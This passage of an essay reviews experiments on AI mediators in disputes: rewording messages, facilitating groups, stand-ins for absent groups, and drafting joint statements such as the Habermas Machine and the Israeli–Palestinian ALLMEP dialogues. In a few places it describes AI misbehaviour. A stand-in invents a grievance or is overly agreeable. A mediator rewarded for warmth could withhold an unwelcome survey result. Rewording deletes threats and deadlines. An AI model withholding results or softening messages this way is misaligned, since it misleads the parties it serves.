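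Ordinary models don't seem to bring the sides together unless they are instructed to. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans either discuss policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, or chat with one about travel. They compared the results with four deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree with each other.

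Average opinions tended to move in the same direction in the polls and the AI conversations. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, while it grew by 0.03 points after the AI conversations, which could easily be chance. So people can hear good arguments from a model and update sensibly without the two parties moving closer together.

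Meeting opponents may not be what closed the gap, since the polls also gave people access to experts and reading material, while the AI conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Hewitt and colleagues had not planned to compare the parties, and they measured opinions about policy, not beliefs about the other party. The finding is still a useful check on Walter's result. Walter's chatbot narrowed the gap because it was instructed to move people from both sides to the same point.

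### Speaking for people who aren't there

The chatbots in Kim's experiment generated opinions as instructed, but an AI stand-in for a real group should get its opinions from the group's members. In *GroupEnvoy*, three Chinese students in Japan spent a session planning how to reduce conflict in an imaginary international dormitory. The researchers gave the transcript, the students' proposals and their self-introductions to Gemini 3 Pro. Nine Japanese students, in groups of three, then worked on the same problem while messaging the model. Eight others read the same material as a document.

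When somebody raised a subject that the Chinese students hadn't discussed, the agent was instructed to explain that it was inferring their view from their backgrounds. This is a good rule for any stand-in, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a reply is based on what people said or is a guess.

Anxiety about dealing with Chinese students fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale among those who used the agent, and by 0.34 among the readers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The agent's users also started more anxious, at 5.30 compared with 4.40, and the two groups finished almost level, at 4.13 and 4.06. The agent may have helped, or its users' anxiety may have fallen more because it started higher.

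The interviews suggest that using the agent had a drawback. Some participants stopped trying to imagine the Chinese students' point of view because they assumed the agent would do it for them. Most of the readers could picture the students as individuals, while many of the agent's users felt they were dealing with a summary of a group. Almost no one in either condition changed their view of Chinese people in general.

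Two of the three Chinese students later checked all 30 of the agent's replies. One judged that 29 matched what the group had said or the student's own views, and the other judged that 28 did. In the replies that did not match, the agent mixed up two students' life stories, exaggerated a point that one student disagreed with, and brought up a cultural conflict that nobody had mentioned.

That is a good record for a dormitory exercise, but errors matter more in a dispute. If one or two replies in every 30 are wrong, a stand-in that sends 300 messages will misstate its group's position 10 to 20 times. An invented grievance is especially dangerous because listeners already expect the other side to be more hostile than it is, so they will probably believe it.

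The check also can't show whether the people an agent is based on represent their group. Two students can say whether the agent was faithful to them, but not whether three volunteers are typical of Chinese students in Japan. An agent that stands in for all the residents but is based on the three who came to every meeting could repeat their views perfectly and still caricature everybody else. Without any transcripts, a model would have to rely on what people have written about the residents, and the angriest people have probably written the most.

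A stand-in can also be too nice. Some of the Japanese students felt that the agent was accommodating them, and one doubted that real Chinese students would be so agreeable. If the shopkeepers practise with a stand-in that is more agreeable than the residents, they may be unprepared for the real conversation.

An operator could test for these faults before using a stand-in by putting the same survey questions to it and to a random sample of the group, then comparing both the average answers and how widely they vary. A stand-in that always gives the majority view would get the average about right but hide the quarter of residents who disagree, who may be the people the shopkeepers most need to hear about. Members of the group should also read the stand-in's replies during the talks and have the power to withdraw them.

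### Opinions about the street and beliefs about the neighbours

It is easy to read all of these experiments as evidence that AI "reduces polarization", but they changed different things.

| Chatbot | Own opinion on the issue | Feelings about opponents | Belief about where opponents stand | About a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent who agrees (Kim and colleagues) | No change | Warmer | Closer | Effects gone |
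| Listener who disagrees (Hruschka and Appel) | More moderate | Warmer | Not measured | Not measured |
| Persuader for the middle (Walter) | More moderate | No warmer | Not measured | Opinion change remained |

The only change known to have lasted is in people's opinions on the issue, which a mediator has the least right to change. A mediator that persuades the shopkeepers to want a car-free street has argued the residents' case for them. If it instead shows the shopkeepers that few residents want the shops to close, they can still oppose the plan as much as before, but for better reasons.

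A correction should be judged by whether people's beliefs become more accurate. Suppose the shopkeepers guess, on average, that 60 percent of residents would be glad to see the small shops close, and a survey finds that 15 percent would. If their average guess drops to 25 percent after they talk to the mediator, their error falls from 45 points to 10. None of the three experiments in the table measured accuracy this way.

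The survey might also find that 70 percent of residents want the shops gone. A mediator that its operator rewards for warmth would score better by withholding this result, so the parties should agree beforehand that both will see the results, whatever they show. They should also jointly write the questions and choose who collects the answers. Druckman's experiment suggests that a shopkeeper who helped design the survey will find it harder to dismiss the result. The mediator should ask both sides for their guesses again a month later, because the first correction may have worn off by then.

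## Rewording messages and facilitating talks between members

A survey can show the shopkeepers what most residents think, but eventually some members of each group will have to talk, in a hall or in a group chat. An AI mediator can suggest better wording for their messages or run the discussion. Whoever sets up such talks is assuming that contact between the groups will do more good than harm, an assumption psychologists have been testing for about ninety years.

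### When meeting the other side helps

In 1954, Gordon Allport set out the main theory, known as contact theory, which holds that contact reduces prejudice when the two groups have equal status in the situation, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the backing of authorities, law or custom. Residents and shopkeepers planning a street market together, with the council's support, would come close to meeting these conditions, unlike two sides shouting at each other in a public meeting.

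Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, pooled 515 studies covering 250,089 people in 38 countries. People who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced, with a modest correlation of about −0.21. Allport's conditions strengthened the effect but weren't essential. In a second article, *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?* (2008), they tested whether contact works by teaching people about the other group, making them less anxious about meeting it, and increasing empathy.

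Tolerant people may seek out more contact, which would produce the same correlation. Pettigrew and Tropp replied that the more rigorous studies found larger effects. But *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* notes that only 5 percent of the studies they reviewed were experiments. Its search found just 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day later, and their findings were much less clear.

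In one of them, Scacco and Warren gave Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria 16 weeks of computer classes, some mixed and some for one religion only. The mixed classes didn't reduce prejudice. Men from the mixed classes discriminated less than men from the single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes increased discrimination. A mediator that spends weeks with groups of shopkeepers and groups of residents separately could also increase discrimination.

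Contact can also go badly. *Can Caring Create Prejudice?* describes a study of Europeans' contact with people from neighbouring countries, in which bad experiences were a third as common as good ones but had more influence on attitudes. It also cites a survey of 1,383 Germans in which good contact had the stronger link to prejudice. According to *The contact hypothesis and the virtual revolution*, later work suggests that which kind of contact matters more depends on whether people stigmatise or admire the other group. If so, the risk may differ between disputes.

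Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good conversation lowers hostility by one point, a bad one raises it by four, and three in four conversations go well. Twelve conversations would then raise hostility by three points overall. If a facilitator turned one of the three bad conversations into a good one, the twelve would instead lower hostility by two points. In this example, preventing the worst conversations matters more than improving the good ones.

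The two sides may not benefit equally. *The Wallpaper Effect* reports that the link between contact and lower prejudice is weaker among minorities (−0.18) than among majorities (−0.23). One explanation is that majority members mostly worry about seeming prejudiced, which a friendly chat can relieve, while minority members worry about prejudice they will still face afterward. An average across both groups could hide this difference.

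### Suggesting kinder words

In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues reported the founding experiment on AI rewording. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who didn't. In randomly chosen pairs, one person got help from GPT-3, an early large language model. When that person wrote a message of more than four words, the program held it back and offered three rewordings. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite.

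The program offered new suggestions at every other turn, even when the message was already civil. The writer could send one of the suggestions, edit it, or send the original message. Writers accepted the suggestions about two-thirds of the time.

The writers' partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they had felt heard and understood. They also became about 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents and let them argue their case, and the gain was about 6 points in conversations long enough for all four rounds of suggestions. The writers didn't find the conversation any better, which makes sense because the messages they received weren't reworded. But their respect for opponents rose about as much as their partners' did.

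The assistant didn't change anyone's views on gun laws more than an ordinary conversation did. That is the right result for a mediator, since the residents and shopkeepers should be able to treat each other better without either side giving up its position.

However, Argyle and colleagues found no trace of these effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later. Only 44 percent of participants were in conversations that ran to full length, so the 6-point figure also depends on the assumption that the rewording didn't affect who stayed in the conversation.

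*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) used a newer model, GPT-4o, to study whom people choose to keep talking to. The 711 participants discussed a controversial topic in groups of three or four. Each session had four three-minute rounds, and participants could change groups after each round. In some sessions, the model suggested messages that argued firmly for the user's view. In others, its suggestions kept the user's view but acknowledged what the rest of the group thought. A third set of sessions had no AI.

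Without AI, people sorted themselves by opinion about as much at the end as at the start. When the AI's suggestions acknowledged the others, this sorting fell by 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1. When its suggestions pushed the user's own view, the sorting didn't fall significantly, and the groups grew further apart in opinion than they did without AI. Very few people changed their opinions, so the difference came from which people stayed in a group together.

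People could have followed the same strategy without a model, but it is harder to think of a gracious sentence in the middle of an argument than to click on a suggested one. Huq and colleagues later showed other participants a standing instruction to acknowledge others' points and look for common ground, and it had no detectable effect on sorting.

*Relational AI* describes a related experiment in which 482 people chatted and then played a game that measured cooperation. Suggestions tailored to the user's views and style widened the gap between how well people cooperated with their own side and with the other side, while suggestions that accounted for the partner's side closed it.

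These results matter even where nobody has appointed an AI mediator. If the shopkeepers and the residents each ask a chatbot to sharpen their emails, AI is already advising both sides. Huq and colleagues told their one-sided model to reinforce the user's stance "even if it is divisive", so an ordinary writing assistant may do less damage. But its job doesn't require it to consider how the email will look to the other side.

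### A facilitator in Afghan discussion groups

Arguing about gun laws with a stranger online is very different from talking to members of a group that has fought yours. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2024) came much closer to the second situation in *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan*. In spring 2022, less than a year after the Taliban returned to power, they recruited 128 Pashtuns, Tajiks and Hazaras living in Afghanistan and formed 32 groups of four, each with two Pashtuns and two Tajiks or Hazaras. Participants wrote in English under anonymous labels that showed their ethnicity.

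Each group spent two hours drafting a proposal about Afghanistan's frozen assets, then had three days to draft a policy for improving informal settlements. These tasks gave the members a common goal, as Allport recommended.

Twenty-four groups had an automated facilitator, openly labelled as AI, that used technology from before large language models. It classified each comment as an issue, an idea, or an argument for or against, then followed rules to choose a question. It posted about once for every three comments. If someone proposed cultural exchange programmes, for instance, it might ask about the merits of the idea. It couldn't recognise prejudiced remarks.

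Sahab and colleagues measured prejudice by asking how close a relationship people would accept with a member of the other group, on a scale from 1 (marriage) to 7 (exclusion from the country). They measured anxiety about meeting the other group on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Before | After two hours | After three more days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice, with facilitator (24 groups) | 3.04 | 2.94 | 2.78 |
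| Prejudice, without (8 groups) | 2.50 | 2.84 | 3.00 |
| Anxiety, with facilitator | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Anxiety, without | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.20 |

Prejudice fell by 0.26 points with the facilitator and rose by 0.50 without it. The difference between these trends was statistically significant, but there are several reasons to doubt that the facilitator caused all of it.

The people without a facilitator started out 0.54 points less prejudiced than those with one, and ended up only 0.22 points more prejudiced. Unusually high and low scores tend to move towards the average when researchers measure them again, which could explain some of the fall in the group with a facilitator and some of the rise in the group without one. The starting gap wasn't statistically significant, but with only 32 people in the comparison condition, even a fairly large gap could fail to be.

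About two-thirds of the difference in trends also comes from the rise without the facilitator, which wasn't significant by itself. Those 32 people were in just eight conversations, so two or three that went badly could account for much of the rise.

The statistical tests make this problem worse because they treat participants as independent, although people in the same group read the same messages and one hostile argument can raise all four of their scores. If changes in prejudice within a group had a correlation of 0.2, a rough correction for groups of four would divide the test statistic by 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance would then rise from about 1 percent to about 6 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold. The real correlation could be higher or lower.

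The anxiety result has a different weakness. Almost all participants began near the bottom of the scale, so there was little anxiety to reduce. They were English-speaking university graduates who had volunteered for paid discussions with other ethnic groups, and Sahab and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not represent the average Afghan.

The experiment is still valuable because hardly anyone has tested an AI facilitator among groups with a recent history of deadly conflict. People with the facilitator contributed about 26 ideas each, compared with 20 for those without it, and wrote about a quarter more words. It made no significant difference whether the facilitator concentrated on raising issues, asking for ideas, or both. Perhaps dull questions helped by keeping people on the task. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of facilitated and unfacilitated groups, and analysing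 the results by group, would be a better next step than trying a more capable chatbot.

### People like facilitators that don't produce agreement

A language model can summarise a discussion and respond to what people mean, which the Afghan facilitator couldn't. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps groups agree. The 879 participants met online in groups of three, and each group held three five-minute discussions about how to divide money among charities, with different charities each time. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the participants' final choices, giving more weight to groups that agreed more.

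The first study, with 204 people, compared three small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The second, with 675, compared no facilitator with two versions of Google's model. One summarised the discussion, and the other checked for problems such as participants agreeing too quickly and asked questions when it found them.

Neither version significantly increased agreement, yet participants clearly preferred having a facilitator. There was little room for improvement, because the median agreement score was already 91 out of 100 after the first discussion. The participants were also choosing between good causes and had no grievance against each other, so the result is weak evidence of whether a facilitator could help angry neighbours.

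The paper shows that popularity is a poor measure of a facilitator. Many people praised the AI for making sure that everyone was heard. But the AI facilitators didn't make speaking turns more equal, and people didn't report feeling more heard (4.4 out of 5 with AI, 4.5 without). In the first study, OpenAI's model wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote about 100.

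The facilitators also changed where the money went. Groups with the question-asking version gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without AI, and groups with the summarising version gave it 3.8 points less. Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, but the transcripts contain a possible explanation. When a facilitator repeated somebody's unusual proposal in a summary, everybody else used it as a starting point.

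The same could easily happen on the high street. Suppose a resident says, half joking, that the street could be closed five days a week. The AI includes "five days" in its summary, and the group spends the next twenty minutes arguing about whether to reduce it to four. A facilitator should list all the proposals and who made them, rather than repeat one number by itself.

A more direct way to equalise speaking time is to control who speaks. In *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, Mendelson, Siu and colleagues (2026) used Stanford University's automated moderator for video discussions in six countries, including Nigeria, India and Brazil. It managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and stepped in when somebody was uncivil. The discussions were part of deliberative polls, which also gave participants briefing material and access to experts,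 so the study can't isolate the moderator's effect. It does show that software can run orderly discussions among ordinary citizens in several languages.

Universities already use Sway, a platform that pairs students who disagree. Its AI asks questions to facilitate the discussion and suggests better wording for unconstructive messages. Heterodox Academy's *Sway* (2026) reports that more than 11,000 students have used the platform, and that 56 percent of those who began at one extreme of the opinion scale finished with a more moderate view.

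That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because somebody at the end of a scale can move in only one direction. Some would have moved after a conversation without AI, or just from answering the question twice, and the report has no comparison group to show how many. Sway also flagged fewer than 0.4 percent of messages as unconstructive, so most of these conversations were probably civil to begin with.

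Some people object to the aim itself. In The Verge's *Columbia tries using AI to cool off student tensions*, Joseph Howley, a classics professor at Columbia University, criticised universities for treating dissent as a problem to be solved. If the council hires an AI to keep everyone on the high street polite, the shopkeepers may likewise suspect that the council mainly wants them to complain more quietly.

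### What softer words can remove

To check that the rewording hadn't changed what people were talking about, Argyle and colleagues sorted the original and reworded messages by topic and found the same mix in both. But two messages on the same topic can mean very different things, as these invented examples show.

| What a shopkeeper writes | Softened version | What the residents no longer learn |
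|---|---|---|
| "Close the street before Christmas and we'll see you in court." | "We have serious concerns about a closure before Christmas." | What the shopkeepers will do, and when |
| "Nobody asked us. We read about it in the paper." | "We'd welcome better communication." | That being left out is a grievance of its own |
| "This is an eviction." | "This would be a big change for us." | That the shopkeepers expect to lose their shops |

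The first softened message could be the most damaging. If the shopkeepers really will sue, the residents need to know before they choose a date. Otherwise, they may close the street in November, receive a legal claim in December and conclude that the shopkeepers never negotiated honestly. Fearon's argument about bluffing means that the residents shouldn't believe every threat, but they can't judge a threat if the mediator has deleted it.

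Whether softening a message helps therefore depends on the kind of dispute. In a spiral, removing a gratuitous insult gives the other side one less provocation to answer. But when one side is pushing because it doubts the other will resist, removing a warning encourages it to push further. An AI mediator told only to "be more polite" could make either edit.

Anger can also show what matters most to somebody. If a shopkeeper writes calmly about parking and furiously about being ignored, the residents can tell that another parking space won't settle the matter. An assistant that rewrites both complaints in the same pleasant tone hides this difference. The residents might think the shopkeepers are starting to agree with them.

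The Arthur Vining Davis Foundations' *Faculty use AI to strengthen civil discourse in higher education* explains that Sway steers students away from attributing motives to each other and towards evidence and argument. That is sensible in a seminar, but in a real dispute the other side's motives may be what people are complaining about. If a shopkeeper believes the residents want him gone, he has to be able to say so before anyone can show him that he is wrong.

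Machine translation carries the same risks even when nobody has asked for a gentler tone. French, for example, has a formal and an informal word for "you", and using the wrong one can be an insult that is lost in English. A translation may also have to resolve an ambiguity in the original. The English text of UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text can be read as "from *the* territories", which suggests all of them, and governments have argued about the difference ever since. Diplomats knew that they had two texts, but someone reading a fluent automatic translation on a phone may not realize that the original could be translated differently.

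Political terms need particular care because two sides may use different names for the same city, war or border, and each may see using the other's name as a concession. A translation system tends to choose whichever name is common in the target language. The parties could instead give the mediator a list of disputed terms to leave as written, with a note on what each side means by them.

Asking the sender to approve each message is necessary but offers weak protection. In the experiment by Huq and colleagues, people sent 96.3 percent of the suggestions they used without changing a word. The model's instructions to acknowledge others' points could also lead it to concede some of them. One sample suggestion for a supporter of migration began by agreeing that children's safety was "key". Such a concession hardly matters in a three-minute chat among strangers, but in a negotiation the other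 side may quote it later.

A mediator could reduce this risk by listing every threat, promise, refusal and deadline in the original message and checking that each one survives in the new version. If something is missing, the mediator should ask the sender whether to leave it out. It could also ask the recipient to say in their own words what the message means, and then ask the sender whether that is right. These checks take time, so they are best kept for messages that could change what somebody does.

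### Wondering who wrote the apology

AI's wording may help a conversation, but a kind message may lose some of its value if the recipient thinks a machine wrote it. Huq and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that seem to conflict. In one, Hohenstein and Jung found that AI-suggested replies made people trust their conversation partner more, possibly because the suggestions used warmer language. In the other, Hohenstein and a larger team found that people judged communication less favourably when they believed that AI had produced it or helped with it.

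Stanford GSB reported that people were more open to an opposing political message when they thought an AI had written it. An argument can be good whoever makes it, and a machine may seem to have less of an agenda. But the value of an apology depends on the sender meaning it. If a resident can send "I can see how hard this has been for you" with one click, the shopkeeper who receives it learns very little about the resident. The message is no longer what Kydd calls a costly signal, and it may never have been one.

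Suspicion may matter less when everybody uses the same help openly. In the sessions run by Huq and colleagues, all participants with AI could see suggestions on their own screens, so they could guess that some of the others' courtesy came from the AI. The conversations still became more positive. But the participants were strangers with no past wrongs to apologise for, and the researchers didn't measure how sincere they found each other.

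Some people might prefer to hear a request to back down from a machine. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), a small design study, students said that giving way felt less like losing to a teammate when an AI suggested it. They also worried that the AI might not be neutral or understand the context. The students were reacting to a prototype for project teams, so their responses only suggest what to test in disputes with more at stake.

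The mediator should tell both sides when it offers rewording and let senders mark a message as entirely their own. Nobody will care who worded a note about delivery times. But if the residents' spokesman wants to apologise for laughing at a shopkeeper in the public meeting, he should write the apology himself, even if it is clumsy.

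## Drafting statements that both sides can accept

If the talks go well, the residents and shopkeepers may want to send the council a joint statement. Each side will look for tricks in a draft the other side wrote, which is a good reason to have a mediator write it. A language model can write a dozen drafts in under a minute, so the hard part is choosing one and finding out what people think they have agreed to.

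### Inside the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in their summary held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works like this:

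1. About five people each spend five minutes writing down, in private, what they think about a question and why.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16, judging by what that person wrote.
4. A program treats the predictions as votes and holds a simulated election. The system repeats this process to get several winners, and the people rank those themselves.
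5. Each person privately criticises the statement that came top.
6. The system writes new candidates that take account of the criticisms and holds another simulated election. People rank the revised statements, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

One question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other.

The choice of voting rule matters. Suppose three residents and two shopkeepers rank three possible statements.

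| Who | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residents | Close every weekend | Close on Sundays | No closure |
| One resident | Close on Sundays | Close every weekend | No closure |
| Two shopkeepers | No closure | Close on Sundays | Close every weekend |

If only first choices counted, the Sunday closure would come last with one vote. But three people out of five prefer it to the weekend closure, and a different three prefer it to no closure. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which picks any option that beats every other one head to head, so here it would pick Sundays. The method also keeps drafts from splitting the vote when several of a model's 16 drafts are almost the same.

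However, the method doesn't protect a minority. If the third resident also preferred the weekend closure, that option would beat both alternatives by three votes to two, even though both shopkeepers ranked it last.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences over the candidate statements, while other systems ask for them. People vote on the finalists, so a wrong prediction can't force a bad statement on them, but it can eliminate a good one before anyone sees it. The quality of the predictions also depends on the information used to make them. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) includes a set-up in which a GPT model chooses a consensus statement after reading profiles of 20 voters, with details such as their age, race, occupation and religion. A mediator that worked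 only from such profiles would have to guess people's opinions from these details, whereas the Habermas Machine at least starts from their own words.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received instructions on writing a good group statement and earned a bonus each time the group preferred theirs. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time.

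The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result is weak evidence about how professionals would perform. The comparison also left out the critique round, so it covered only first drafts. A human mediator who could go back to the group and redraft might have done better. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length.

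A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than an amateur's. They found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's advantage therefore seems to be mostly better writing, which it produces within seconds.

The critique round helped. In the three main sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. To test whether they just liked a text they had put more work into, the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everybody wrote critiques but some of the machine's statements didn't use them. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't.

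People's own opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of discussions in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

Eight points is a modest change. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in one in five discussions.

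Another 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement scores didn't change. This could be because they wrote no critiques. But the groups with human mediators wrote none either, and in an exploratory analysis their opinions converged by a similar amount when the human's statement won. The mediator's draft may therefore be what brought people together, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

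It is less clear that a mediator should want this convergence. When a group began divided, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. A group of four residents and one shopkeeper could become unanimous because the shopkeeper changed her mind, but her association would be no closer to a deal.

By one measure, the statements gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. Tessler and colleagues used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, then estimated how far each statement leaned towards each side. People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the second figure as over-weighting the minority. In a dispute between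 groups, some extra weight for the smaller side may be what is needed. But it could also reward complaining, and a participant who noticed this might exaggerate her critique. Participants in the experiments had little reason to try this, because nothing depended on the outcome.

### How far the results stretch

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to match the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions in 2023. The results were similar. Opinions moved on some difficult subjects. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, but opinions on Brexit didn't move. Brexit is probably the closest of the nine questions to a conflict between groups, since many British people had come to see themselves as Leavers or Remainers.

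The same team carried out this repetition. Palomo Hernández observed in *Towards Automating Deliberation* (2025) that only the machine's designers had tested it and that they had not released it to the public. Papers from 2026, including *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* and *Habermolt*, still cite the original experiments as their evidence that the machine works.

The machine also runs on an old model, Chinchilla, which DeepMind built in 2022. Any current model would write better, but it may not be better at predicting what people will accept. Tessler and colleagues found that their small, specially trained system made better predictions than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model of the time. That result may not hold for the models of late 2026, but anyone who builds a mediator from an ordinary chatbot should check its predictions against real votes.

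These experiments differ most from real mediation in the questions they used. A language model generated the questions from examples the researchers wrote, and the researchers then removed any that were likely to provoke offensive comments. That was a reasonable way to protect paid volunteers, but in a real conflict people are often fighting about just such a question. The machine also cannot check facts, so if the shopkeepers and the residents all believe a false figure about traffic, the joint statement may repeat it.

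### Counting agreement by side

The problem in the earlier example, where three residents outvoted two shopkeepers, becomes more serious with larger numbers. Suppose 80 residents and 20 shopkeepers vote on two texts.

| Text | Residents in favour | Shopkeepers in favour | Everybody | Minimum agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close every weekend | 95% | 40% | 84% | 40% |
| Close on Sundays, as a trial | 72% | 70% | about 72% | 70% |

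The weekend closure has more support than the Sunday trial when the mediator counts everybody together, but 12 of the 20 shopkeepers don't support it, and the head of their association couldn't sign it without risking her position. The Sunday trial has a much better chance of lasting.

A statement's *minimum agreement* is the lowest percentage of support it gets in any group. A mediator that ranks statements this way can't improve a statement's score by pleasing only the larger side, and the larger side can't improve it by turning up in greater numbers. If another 100 residents joined and voted like the first 80, overall support for the weekend closure would rise from 84 to almost 90 percent, but its minimum agreement would stay at 40 percent.

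Ranking by minimum agreement is the simplest form of *bridging-based ranking*, a family of methods that favour items approved by people who usually disagree. The social network X uses a more complicated form for Community Notes, the short corrections that users attach to posts. Its program works out from the votes which people tend to vote alike, so nobody has to assign them to sides beforehand. It models each vote using how readily that voter approves of notes in general, how much the note appeals to everybody, and how well the note's slant matches the voter's. A note scores well if it appeals to people whatever their slant.

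Minimum agreement, by contrast, requires somebody to define the sides, and their choice can decide the result. If the mediator counts café owners separately from other shopkeepers, a text that most shopkeepers like may fail because the café owners hate it. Scores are also less stable in small groups. If one person changes their mind, the score moves by five points in a group of 20 shopkeepers and by 20 points in a group of five café owners.

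A worse problem is that any method that rewards agreement favors vague statements. "We all want a lively high street" would get close to 100 percent approval on both sides and rank above any text specific enough to mention a day of the week. The mediator should therefore rank only texts that would commit somebody to something, and put general statements of goodwill in the introduction.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

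These methods have been tried at least once during a war. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes work from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of organisations in the region. Trust between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders had eroded after the attack of 7 October 2023 and the war that followed, and many of those involved doubted that a useful joint discussion was possible.

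The project began with separate rounds for Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, with about 100 participants in all. The organisers treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a separate group because they might not identify fully with either of the others. The first group would have no encouraging news from the other groups, so the organisers asked the Israeli Jews, as the more powerful side, to go first.

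In each round, participants answered questions anonymously online and voted on other people's answers. Nobody could read everything, so software estimated the missing votes. The organisers picked answers with broad support, using both minimum agreement and the Community Notes method. They used both because there were many subgroups by age, gender and religiosity, and under minimum agreement alone a single wrong estimate could have ruled out a good answer. A GPT-4 model then merged answers that made the same point and drafted clear statements, with instructions to keep the participants' own words. Language experts and representatives of the sides checked the drafts.

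Finally, all the participants voted on every statement, with no AI involved in the count. This vote is the design's most valuable safeguard because participants can still reject a statement if the model distorts what they said and a reviewer misses it.

The separate rounds dealt with red lines, meaning words or acts that would make further dialogue impossible. Each group named the lines it would not accept the other side crossing and the lines it would not cross itself. The Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza put calls for forced displacement among their top red lines for the other side, and the Israeli Jews had already said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. Konya and colleagues found a related commitment on the other side for each group's top three demands, though they warn that the pairs are not equivalent. Sharing these results gave each group some evidence that the other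 had limits too. The organisers also compared the groups' values and hopes for the future. Their thinking was similar to that behind GRIT, in that they hoped early points in common would make the next step easier.

One of the Israeli Jews' red lines was that nobody should justify the attack of 7 October, and people reviewing the results worried that this would forbid any discussion of why it happened. They agreed to distinguish justifying the attack, which meant claiming that it was morally right, from explaining what caused it. This distinction came out of a conversation between Israelis and Palestinians, although a language model could have proposed it, and people kept using it in later discussions.

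About 120 people then took part in the joint round, in Hebrew, Arabic and English. They produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 percent agreement in every group. The first demand was for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. They also agreed on five messages to people living in the region.

| Message to residents of the region | Minimum agreement | Place when participants ranked the five |
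|---|---|---|
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Demand the end of occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

The message with the lowest agreement ranked second in importance, and the one with the highest agreement ranked fourth. The top four were close in importance, so their exact order doesn't mean much, but a mediator who kept only the statements with the most agreement could still discard one that people cared about more.

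The second message used the word "occupation", which Konya and colleagues avoided in their own account to stay neutral. Even so, at least 84 percent of every group endorsed the message. An AI mediator instructed to avoid loaded terms might have deleted the word without testing whether the participants could accept it.

These percentages describe people who had already chosen to work for peace, so they don't show whether the wider public on each side would accept the same statements. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the AI contributed, or whether a few weeks of ordinary meetings would have produced the same ten statements. Konya and colleagues say the language model cut drafting time to a few hours, when it can take months, and that machine translation made a live discussion in three languages possible. These benefits are plausible, but they have more to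 do with speed than with reconciliation.

The organisers also published only some of the results. They released statements meant for outside readers but left out figures for individual sides, fearing that somebody might use them to sow division. The precaution makes sense in a war, but outsiders can't see which statements failed or which group was least keen on those that passed.

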